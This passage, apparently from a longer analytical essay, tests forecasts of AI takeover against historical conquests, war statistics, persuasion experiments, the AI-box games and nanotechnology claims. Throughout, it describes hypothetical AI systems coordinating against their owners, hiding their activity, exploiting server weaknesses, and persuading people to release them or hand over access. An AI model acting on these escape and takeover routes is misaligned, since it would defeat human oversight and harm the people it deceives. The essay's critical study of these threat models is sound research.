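Kokotajlo's figures for Tenochtitlan imply that Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took the city. Cortés had entered it with a few hundred men in 1519, lost many of them fighting his way out the following year, and then recovered in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. From there he raised a general revolt. Once he had won, the Spaniards broke the treaties with their allies and ruled them too.

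When he landed, Cortés needed only enough power to attract allies, not more than his opponents had. He then used his allies' soldiers. The most useful lesson of this case for the forecast is that an AI without a body might begin in the same way.

It is harder to say how much of the victory came from skill. Steel and horses let the Spaniards beat much larger forces in open battle. Smallpox killed people on every side but spared most of the Spaniards, who had generally been exposed to it in childhood. In Peru, an epidemic had probably set off a civil war over the succession before Pizarro arrived. Afonso's case helps separate skill from disease, because the peoples of the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese for centuries. He still captured Goa and, a year later, Malacca. But he held only a chain of fortified ports and never controlled the country behind them, so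 the conquest that disease helped least was also the smallest.

The defenders could have predicted some of what happened to them. Any Aztec strategist knew that Tlaxcala was an enemy and that the cities paying tribute resented having to pay, so he could have foreseen that an invader would find allies. He couldn't have foreseen smallpox, and Cortés didn't plan it. Pizarro seized the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting, much as Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage thirteen years earlier. The Incas understood treachery, but they didn't know what had happened in Mexico. The rulers around the Indian Ocean had the most warning, because Portuguese ships had bombarded the Indian port of Calicut in 1500.

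So somebody else already knew most of the facts that the defenders lacked. A superintelligence using science that no human has discovered would leave its opponents worse informed than the Incas were. But even the outcome would have been hard to predict in Tenochtitlan, where a forecaster would have seen a few hundred strangers win battles against thousands and then flee the city with heavy losses.

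The three cases are also all victories, so they show that a small force can win but not how often it does. To estimate that, a forecaster has to count the failures too. Juan Ponce de León died in 1521 of a wound he received while trying to found a colony in Florida. Another expedition landed about 300 men there in 1528, and four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

### Wars between unequal sides

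The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft did count them, for wars since 1800. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the figure for the stronger side, since great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times as powerful as its opponent. Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, a book of 2005, found that the weaker side won 28.5 per cent of the time, and that its share rose in every period:

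| Period | Unequal wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |
| 1800–2003 | 200 | 57 | 28.5% |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The overall figure of 28.5 per cent represents 57 victories for the weaker side in 200 wars. All 57 fall within the four periods, which contain 198 wars, so the other two wars, in Afghanistan and Iraq, must count as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, so a researcher scoring the Afghan war today would probably score it differently. The last period also has only 43 wars, so the weaker side's share of victories in it could be about 15 percentage points too high or too low by chance.

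The measure of power leaves out wealth, because no national income figures exist before the 1920s, and it treats technology as a multiplier of power rather than a part of it. The mix of wars also changed. Arreguín-Toft accepts that colonial wars may be a special case, but replies that something about them must then have outweighed the difference in power.

The measure's biggest limitation for the AI forecast is that it leaves out skill. An AI would probably enter a conflict with less money, fewer machines and no soldiers. Sides that were far behind in men have won more than a quarter of these wars, so humanity's greater resources aren't enough reason to dismiss the forecast. But in an earlier version of the data, the weaker side started only 11 of the wars. In most of the others it was resisting an attack and could win by holding on until the attacker gave up. An AI that only wanted to keep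 running would be in a similar position, but one that wanted to control the world would have to do much more.

Arreguín-Toft's article *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) attributed the weaker side's victories to strategy. If both sides fight set battles, the stronger one uses its full advantage and wins quickly. If the weaker side turns to guerrilla war, it avoids battle and attacks its opponent's will to continue. Delay helps it because leaders who expected a quick victory lose support at home. Andrew Mack had earlier argued that the weaker side wins because it has more at stake. Arreguín-Toft objected that powerful states often persuade themselves that their survival is at stake too. Britain, for example, went to war in South Africa because it thought its empire depended on India and the route to India depended on the Cape.

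Guerrillas fighting a larger force need a refuge and a population that will feed and inform them. They also depend on the enemy's restraint, because they leave their families and farms within its reach. An AI with the larger force would have no voters to grow tired of the war, and it might not care how many civilians it killed. The 51 per cent in the second-to-last row of the table is therefore probably too hopeful for humans fighting such an AI as guerrillas.

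### Vietnam and Ukraine

The Vietnam War is a favourite example of clever people losing to opponents with far fewer resources. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, staffed his department with young quantitative analysts known as the Whiz Kids. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that they managed what they could count, such as casualties, bombing sorties and kill ratios. The numbers improved while the United States lost the war. American strategists assumed that North Vietnam would stop supporting the insurgency in the South once casualties reached a certain level. According to Arreguín-Toft, McNamara concluded in 1967 that inflicting that many casualties would have amounted to virtual genocide.

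Someone who expects an AI to win can reply that the Whiz Kids were brilliant only by human standards, and that a better mind would have noticed that kill ratios didn't measure progress. That is probably true, but noticing the mistake wouldn't necessarily have won the war. There may have been no way to win, at least for a side with limits on what it would do. If no acceptable amount of force could have broken North Vietnam, the best possible adviser would have told the president not to fight. An AI with fewer scruples than McNamara would have more options, but they would come from its ruthlessness rather than its intelligence.

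The same essay compares shaping history to poker. A strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5 per cent of the money wagered, and over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands, luck matters more than skill. Humanity will live through the arrival of powerful AI only once. The essay is about people trying to make AI go well, but the point also applies to an AI trying to seize power, if it gets only one attempt. A small edge would then help very little, so the forecast depends on the AI having a large one. An AI could improve its odds by waiting for a favourable moment, as long as nobody switched it off or built a rival in the meantime.

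In February 2022 many analysts were too confident in Russia, the stronger side. As Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days of a full invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February, and by early April its forces had withdrawn from the area around Kyiv.

Arreguín-Toft's measure would have given reason for more caution. Russia had about 145 million people and 900,000 active troops, against Ukraine's 43 million and 200,000. By this measure, Russia was about 15 times as powerful as Ukraine, or 7.6 times after halving, so the war would count as unequal. The stronger side had won about half of such wars since 1950. The analysts knew how many tanks and aircraft Russia had, but they misjudged how well its army would use them and how hard Ukrainians would fight. Forecasters could just as easily misjudge an AI, because nobody has seen how one performs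 in a real conflict.

However, the Ukraine example is as selectively chosen as the conquests. Analysts who expected Iraq's army to collapse quickly in 2003 were right, and people seldom cite them. Ukraine shows that confident forecasts based on resources can fail badly, but not how often they do.

### Numbers instead of genius

The conquests and wars mix skill with numbers and resources, so a forecaster can't tell from them what skill alone would achieve. Karnofsky's argument in his Cold Takes post avoids this problem because his several hundred million AIs are no more skilled than capable people. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that the first of them arrives around 2036. The copies would then earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies per machine, which could increase their number to billions. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine that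 many highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. He thinks most of us would worry, which seems right.

People already know how to do every step in the argument, so it doesn't depend on an unnamed super-skill. Copies of the AI could look for security holes in the servers they run on and make it appear that they were still working for their owners. They could accumulate weapons or robots in property that people rented for them. Meanwhile, most of the copies would behave well, as rebels do before a revolution.

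The argument instead assumes that several hundred million AIs share an aim and act together, including the ones governments and companies would be relying on for their defence. Karnofsky uses this assumption to answer the objection that rival AIs would keep each other in check, since AIs that are all on one side provide no balance of power. But that makes coordination the most important premise in the argument. If half of the copies remained loyal to their owners, the humans would have as many AIs as the rebels, and all the soldiers and power stations as well. The AIs also have to find their refuge from shutdown in time, and humans need to have built them enough hardware.

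In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a hundred times as many researchers are worth much less than researchers with a hundred times as long to work, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. A hundred million copies could try many ideas at once, but they would still have to wait for one experiment to finish before planning the next. Their numbers would therefore help more with work they can divide up, such as searching software for weaknesses, than with a long chain of discoveries.

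Coordination also matters to the comparison with Microsoft, which Barnett and colleagues described as hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Microsoft is held back partly by its staff. If its executives planned a coup, many employees would refuse to help and some would call the police. Karnofsky assumes that his AIs all cooperate, so none of them would refuse or report the others. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test acted in ways that their operators had not foreseen. This shows that people can misjudge what such systems will do, but not that the systems would defeat determined opponents.

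If AIs do pass through a stage like Microsoft's, it will help humans only if it lasts long enough. The East India Company received its charter in 1600 and spent about a century and a half as a trading company before it won control of Bengal, so Bengal's rulers had generations to notice what it was becoming. If Karnofsky is right about the hardware, AIs could go from a single working system to hundreds of millions of copies soon after training ended, and people would have far less time to correct their mistakes.

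## Check the persuasion route

Cortés found allies because Tlaxcala was already hostile to the Aztecs. In many forecasts, an AI can recruit people more generally, by being so persuasive that they do what it asks whatever they wanted beforehand. This ability is usually called "superpersuasion". People who argue about it often mean different things by the word, from a slightly better sales pitch to something like mind control.

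### What the word covers

| Level | What the persuader can get people to do | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Salesman | Buy a car they were half thinking of buying | A good dealer |
| Expert's edge | Change their minds more often than the best professionals could manage in the same setting | None, by definition |
| Charismatic leader | Drop their own plans and devote their lives to a cause | The founder of a religion |
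| Mass personalised influence | The same, for millions of people at once, each in a private conversation | Advertisers and political movements, which fit messages to groups |
| Control | Anything their bodies are capable of | None |

Superpersuasion proper starts at the second row, and which row a forecaster has in mind matters a great deal. An AI with an expert's edge could raise more money than a charity's best fundraisers and still fail to persuade a government that had decided not to listen, whereas an AI with complete control over behaviour would only need to speak to the right general to win. Evidence that an AI has reached one row is only weak evidence that any AI could reach the rows below it.

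Even the third row may be harder to reach than the human examples suggest. Grigori Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian tsar and tsarina, but they had a haemophiliac son and believed Rasputin could heal him. Other people at court saw what was happening, and some murdered him. If leaders like Rasputin succeed mainly because they meet people who are desperate for one, an AI with the same talent couldn't have the same effect on just anyone it chose. But it could talk to far more people than Rasputin did and look for the desperate ones.

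### Altman's forecast

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman posted a prediction that AI would surpass people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and that this could have "some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). Marginal Revolution's blog post *AI Worship* (2023) called the forecast clearly true and predicted new religions. It expected an app that tells users what Jesus would say to become an app for talking to Jesus, and AIs to then out-debate the clergy about what the old texts mean. That prediction belongs in the third and fourth rows of the table.

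*Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on LessWrong, guesses the opposite order, with superhuman mathematics arriving long before superhuman persuasion. The reason is that a model can learn quickly where somebody can check its answers, but when it is learning to persuade, it has to wait to find out whether anyone changed their mind.

Altman didn't say how persuasive the AI would be, at what, or compared with whom, so we can only score his forecast one row at a time. The forecast in the second row has come true, at least for typed conversations. The evidence comes mainly from two sets of experiments by overlapping teams at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

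### Chatbots and political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to argue for one side of one of 707 issues, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

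Krywko (2025), in *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, reported that the models moved opinion by 9.4 points on average and that the best ordinary model moved it by nearly 12. A conversation was 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

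In the study, larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in the training OpenAI gave them afterwards, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a second model that scored at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one it rated most persuasive. This raised a small free model from about 6 points to 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o.

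Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best. Models given this instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Psychological techniques did worse than the plain instruction. These included appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks sympathetic questions and lets people reflect on their views. Giving the model personal details about the listener, such as age, party and reasons for holding the opinion, added less than half a point.

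The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested that this happens because a model that has to supply a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones.

Krywko concluded that the models "fell far short of superhuman persuasiveness". That may fairly describe the gap between these results and the lower rows of the table, since the chatbots gained little from knowing their listeners and nothing from psychological tricks. But the study included no human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether the models were better or worse than people, or whether twelve points is small compared with what a good human would get.

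Some other results from the same period look more dramatic. Rand told AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the model most heavily optimised for persuasion had moved opponents by 25 points, but this was the best model rather than a typical one, and opponents have more room to move. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes, roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. Similar chatbots moved Canadian and Polish voters by about 10 points. The smaller American effect suggests that persuasion is harder when people have already made up their minds, as most Americans had about Donald Trump.

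### Against people who argue for a living

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals and then had a typed conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. The researchers didn't tell them which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

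The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They held a three-week tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

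| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and spent about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and ask what the AI would have said at any point. The lead in the last row compares these debaters with the AI models in that round alone. Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching seems to have closed about a third of it. Even that is uncertain, because the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

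No individual did better than the AI either. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Among listeners who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Limiting the AI to the debaters' speed and length did eliminate its lead over the coached debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and machine, the number of claims predicted very well how much listeners changed their views. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and listeners could hardly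 tell.

In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person above the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The experiment tested whether the AI could change what people do, which is a different skill from changing what they say, and compared it with canvassers doing their normal job. However, the listeners were only deciding what to do with £1 that they had just been given.

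#### What the experiments leave out

All of this took place in single text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends, doctors and experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that meeting face to face might favour humans. The listeners were also paid volunteers. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the institute's summary of the 2025 study, warns that nobody knows how many people would sit through such long conversations outside a survey. Krywko notes that an AI can't persuade you once you have closed the chat window.

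The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked the listeners their opinions again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

How long persuasion needs to last depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wanted to win an election or found a religion would have to keep people persuaded, and would probably have to talk to them repeatedly. But if it wanted a password or ten minutes of internet access, it would make no difference if the listener regretted the decision an hour later.

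#### From one conversation to millions

Mass personalised influence, the fourth row of the table, requires reaching many people as well as persuading them. Suppose an AI moves everyone it talks to by 12.9 points but can get only one voter in ten to talk to it. Average opinion across the electorate would move by 1.3 points, and most of that shift would be gone by the following year. That could decide a close election, but it wouldn't make a country obey the AI.

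Reaching people is also still expensive. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports two survey experiments that put the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. Chatbots and traditional methods were equally persuasive, but traditional methods were easier to scale up. An AI that already had hundreds of millions of regular users, as general-purpose chatbots do, wouldn't have this problem. Its users come to it for help with their own work, which gives it many chances to raise a subject.

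Personalisation may add less to persuasion than people think. If knowing a person's age, party and reasons adds half a point, a million tailored conversations have only a small advantage over a million copies of the same good one, at least for today's models. Advertisers already divide the public into groups, and people may not differ enough for tailoring to a million individuals, instead of a hundred types, to change the result.

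### What a lead of a few points can settle

These experiments show that it is possible to be more persuasive than expert humans in a typed conversation. They are much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything. A forecaster who thinks persuasion peaks slightly above the best humans would expect the models of 2026 to beat debaters by a few points, but so would one who thinks a superintelligence could control whoever listened to it.

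If persuasion keeps growing by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, size alone won't produce anything like control. Going from a shift of 10 points to one of 40 would take about 19 such increases, which nobody will ever build. But the two versions of GPT-4o show that developers can gain more by changing the training than by multiplying the computing power a hundredfold, and no one has a trend line for gains from training changes.

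The result with the slowed-down AI is better evidence because it concerns the cause of the advantage. The AI lost its entire lead when it had to write short messages slowly. If it had understood people more deeply than the debaters did, it should have kept some of that lead. So far, AI wins by knowing many facts and typing them very fast. That advantage might shrink on the telephone, where it takes two minutes to speak 300 words, though nobody tested this. In the password trial described earlier, an AI that could only telephone the staff might do little better than a good human fraudster.

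An average also doesn't show how many people could be fully persuaded, which matters most to an AI that needs only one accomplice. A mean shift of 13 points could come from everybody moving 13 points or from 13 people in a hundred moving all the way. If each of a company's 200 employees had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving in, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. If the employees reported strange requests and the company stopped the calls after the first 20, that chance would fall to 18 per cent, even if the AI were just as persuasive.

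More informative tests would measure how the AI's lead over humans changes as listeners resist harder. The 2026 data contain two hints. The lead was bigger among people who initially opposed the proposal (8.7 points) than among those who were already fairly favourable (3.7), although people who already agree have less room to move. It was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). Neither group had anything to lose by changing their minds. A forecaster who believes the strong claim should expect an AI's lead to survive, or even grow, when listeners have been warned and have a lot at stake, and someone could test that with the next generation of models.

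### The mind as a system with faults

Yudkowsky's case for the strong claim doesn't depend on trends in chatbots. In his dialogue written as a quiz show, one character tells a sceptic to picture a computer-security expert instead of a debate. The expert treats the brain as a system of parts and searches for inputs that make it malfunction. In a secure program, certain guarantees must hold whatever anyone types into it. A comparable guarantee for a mind might be that it never accepts a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, and no one's mind meets that standard.

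Yudkowsky answers sceptics who say they can simply refuse to be persuaded by arguing that an AI could make use of the refusal. It might steer a stubborn man into concluding that he has won the argument and that nothing it says can affect him, so that he keeps talking to it without taking precautions.

This is a good reply to people who think firmness is a complete defence. Confidence tricksters have always done well out of people who were sure nobody could fool them. But for an AI to gain control this way, a person must have a fault that leads to the particular action the AI wants, and the AI must be able to find that fault and trigger it with words. KataGo's attackers could practise on a frozen copy of their opponent, but the AI would have no such copy of a person.

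Bryan Caplan, who bet against Yudkowsky on the end of the world, rejects the strongest version of the persuasion forecast. He is confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe couldn't find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. He is very probably right about the ten words. But an AI that wanted power would have little use for his suicide, and it could spend months on the conversation. It would want someone to rent a server or forward a file, and people do things like that every day for strangers who write to them with a plausible story. Caplan's objection counts against only the bottom row of the table.

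Others argue more generally that a text channel reveals too little about the person using it. Two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other. Anyone who sees only the screen has little idea what is running underneath. Similarly, an AI that knows a person only through typed replies has little information about their brain. Someone who types 40 words a minute for two hours without a break will have given it 4,800 words, which isn't much to reconstruct a brain from.

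The AI can learn what people have in common from the enormous amount they have written, so it needs the conversation only to learn what is specific to this person. Whether that is enough depends on how much of what makes someone give in is common to everybody. The small effect of personal details in the 2025 study could mean that such details don't matter much, or that current models use them poorly.

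There is hardly any evidence for the bottom row. Scientists have switched seizures on and off in rats, but they did it by making neurons sensitive to light and shining light on the exposed brain. A seizure is also a breakdown, which is presumably far easier to cause than a purposeful action such as walking across a room and typing a password. Hypnotists need a willing subject in a calm setting, and even then the usual view is that they can't make people harm themselves. A much better understanding of the brain might remove these limits, but hypnosis may already achieve most of the control that is possible.

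### The AI-box experiments

The best-known attempt to test this directly is more than twenty years old. People used to tell Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it in sealed hardware and spoke to it only through a text terminal, because they could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI while the other person played the "gatekeeper", and to pay them a small sum if they had not let the AI out by the end.

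He played the first two games with only secrecy and a two-hour minimum agreed, and wrote down the full rules afterward. The main rules are these.

- The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real.
- The gatekeeper has to let the AI out knowingly. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint.
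- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the whole of the agreed time, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character.
- The gatekeeper alone decides. There is no committee, and no consulting friends.
- If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real.
- Neither player ever reveals what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree.

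Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell for $10 and David McFadzean for $20. People then began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped, saying he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

The gatekeeper who lost the third game later said he had gone in intending not to care about the money, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a real motive to win, and he still favoured keeping AIs in boxes. So all three wins came against people who had little at stake or had decided not to care about it. Five games are far too few to prove that stakes explain the pattern, but a sceptic would have predicted the same pattern.

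Other players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports winning one game as gatekeeper and another as the AI after an earlier defeat. Tuxedage later lost two more games. Tuxedage had changed the rules to stop gatekeepers from browsing the web or typing "k" after every message, relied on a script prepared in advance, and recommended playing on the gatekeeper's emotions. Tuxedage still thought that gatekeepers should win by default and called the exceptions statistical anomalies. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes a more recent player's loss.

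SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost Tuxedage's game, said after some thought that he or she no longer stood by the decision to let the AI out. By then the game was already lost, just as regret comes too late once someone has given away a password.

#### What the games can show

Yudkowsky kept the games secret because people who knew what had worked on one gatekeeper would say that it wouldn't have worked on them, and miss the point that the AI player would have tried something else on them. That's a fair reason, but the secrecy also means that nobody outside the games can check whether the players kept to the rules, whether the arguments would work on a person with a real job to lose, or whether the gatekeeper just found it more interesting to say yes. Collusion seems unlikely, since someone fixing the games probably wouldn't have gone on to lose two for large sums. Yudkowsky calls the results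 "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Several people said they couldn't imagine being talked into opening the box, and a human then talked them into it within a few hours. These anecdotes are enough to show that being unable to think of an argument that would work doesn't guarantee that you would refuse. But the games don't give a success rate that applies to other people, because the players selected themselves and a handful of people played nearly all the known games.

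Some differences between the game and a real box make the game easier for the gatekeeper, and others make it harder. The AI player is only human, has a couple of hours, and can't win by trickery, whereas a real gatekeeper would have to hold out every working day for years against something much cleverer. But a real gatekeeper could leave the room, ask colleagues, and check whether a promised cancer cure worked. Prisons hold thousands of people of ordinary human intelligence who have every reason to talk their way out and years to try, but few succeed because no single guard has the authority to release them. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time to play it.

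The box is now a less natural starting point because companies give the public access to their AI systems from the day of release. An AI doesn't need to persuade a lone guard before it can speak to anyone else, so it can find a gullible person more easily. The game is also harder to use as a guide, since members of the public, unlike gatekeepers, can stop replying.

### Giving people what they want

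The last objection is that much of what looks like skill with words is an exchange. A car dealer has a car to sell, an employer can offer a salary, and a friend who asks a favour can later return it or resent the refusal. An AI that has only words can't pay anybody, and a person who is tired of its arguments can close the laptop without hurting anyone they will have to face again. If exchange accounts for most of people's influence over one another, then even a perfect talker would have much less influence than a charismatic leader.

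The objection is strong against a confined AI with no money or reputation, but it weakens once the AI becomes useful. Someone whose AI adviser has been right about their tax, health and business for three years has good reason to follow its next recommendation, without being tricked. The same is true of a minister whose department runs better on its advice. An AI could gain a great deal of power this way while being no more eloquent than a competent civil servant, and it would be hard to say at what point anyone had been manipulated.

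If the AI's influence comes from the quality of what it can supply, persuasion is no longer a separate route. In the box game, the AI player can type that the cure for cancer is ready, and the rules make that true. A real AI would have to find the cure, get someone to make it, and show that it works in patients.

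## Check the science and engineering route

Much of the persuasion route depends on superior science and engineering, the other route that forecasters most often name, because an AI that promises a cure for cancer has to be able to produce one. Supporters of the science and engineering route expect the AI to win with inventions that nobody has made yet. This claim is hard to check, because anyone who could fully describe such an invention would already have invented it. But people can learn something about inventions that don't exist yet by studying what nature has built or by calculating what known physics allows.

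### What nature has already built

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that algae are already factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves. A population of algae can double in less than a day. Inside each cell, molecular machines called ribosomes join amino acids into whatever protein the genetic instructions specify. Ribosomes are almost the same in porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria. Some of the proteins they make build things that aren't protein, including bone.

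An example like this proves that physics permits something, however unlikely it seems. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat it as a minimum for what is possible, because evolution works under restrictions that human engineers don't have. It keeps only changes that help straight away, so it rarely finds designs that need several changes at once. The nerve between a giraffe's brain and its throat is some fifteen feet long, running down the whole neck, round the main artery and back up, because the same path was short in fish. Proteins hold their folded shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Human engineers have built aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds at more than ten times the speed.

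This is a good argument, but algae only show that machines with the abilities of algae are possible. The machines in AI forecasts would need to copy themselves as algae do while also being far stronger, working almost anywhere and obeying orders, and no organism combines all of that. *grey goo is unlikely*, a technical critique named after the fear of tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything, examines the proposed improvements on living cells one at a time. For example, most 3D printers work by melting material, but a microscopic machine can't keep one part of itself much hotter than the rest. A machine containing a lot of a rare material would struggle to find enough of it to make copies. Iron shortages already limit how fast algae grow in many places, which is one reason algae that can double in a day haven't covered the planet.

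### What physics allows

In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated how small a library could be. He put the information in all the books ever written at about 10^15 bits and allowed 100 atoms for each bit. That comes to 10^17 atoms, enough to fill a cube about 0.13 millimetres wide, about the size of the smallest visible speck of dust. He knew that 100 atoms per bit was enough because DNA uses about 50.

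Nobody sells anything that small today. A 2-terabyte memory card for a phone holds 17.6 trillion bits, or one fifty-seventh of a petabit. If Anyone Builds It gives the size of the card's storage element as 0.6 millimetres per side, and a cube that size has about 105 times the volume of Feynman's speck. On those figures, the card stores information about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman thought possible. The real gap must be larger, because the chips inside such a card are several millimetres across. The whole card measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, and over that volume its density is about 4.6 million times lower than Feynman's figure.

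Feynman was right about the physics and the direction of progress, at a time when a computer filled a room. But his calculation included no date. Sixty-seven years later, the electronics industry is still thousands or millions of times short of his figure, despite being one of the best-funded engineering efforts in history.

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky made a similar calculation for rockets in 1903. His equation was

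final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Escaping the Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. If the exhaust leaves at 1 kilometre per second, roughly what gunpowder gives, the rocket must weigh some 73,000 times as much full as empty, which nobody can build. Liquid hydrogen burning in liquid oxygen gives about 4.5 kilometres per second, and the ratio drops to 12. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space and gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before any rocket got there. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead with communications satellites, working out that three of them, in fixed positions above the equator, could relay telephone and television signals to nearly the whole world. He was right about the result but got some of the means wrong, picturing the satellites as stations with crews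 aboard.

Epoch AI uses rockets and satellites as evidence that such reasoning works, but admits that it selected them to illustrate its point and that a list including the failures might look much less favorable. Suppose a hundred engineers each calculate that a different machine is possible, and fifty years later people have built ten of them. A list of only those ten would make the method seem infallible because it would omit the ninety that had not been built.

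Some forecasts of new technology have already failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and its best-known advocate, the engineer Eric Drexler, had earlier given a rough figure of 2015. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or corundum sphere a thousandth of a millimetre wide that held gas at 1,000 atmospheres. He calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, so that a person could hold their breath for four hours. Nobody has built one, though nobody has shown that it breaks a law of physics. A forecast that an AI would win with a new technology needs the technology to arrive before people can respond, and calculations like these don't show when it would arrive.

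### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler's own proposal is the invention that comes up most often in arguments about an AI takeover. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he analysed machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exact positions, a method called mechanosynthesis. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to making Lego models by shaking a bag of bricks, and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick where you want it. Drexler calculated that tiny factories of this kind could double in number every hour. Yudkowsky and Soares think they could do so using only sunlight and air, and that an AI that built them just months ahead of its competitors could destroy all its rivals.

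They concede that a technology can be physically possible without early superhuman AIs being able to build it. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could build it, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking. They add that their book doesn't depend on this guess, since its takeover story leaves such machines out. Ruling out nanotechnology would therefore weaken their forecast of the outcome but not refute it, because an AI without an overwhelming weapon would have to win more slowly, and people would have longer to notice.

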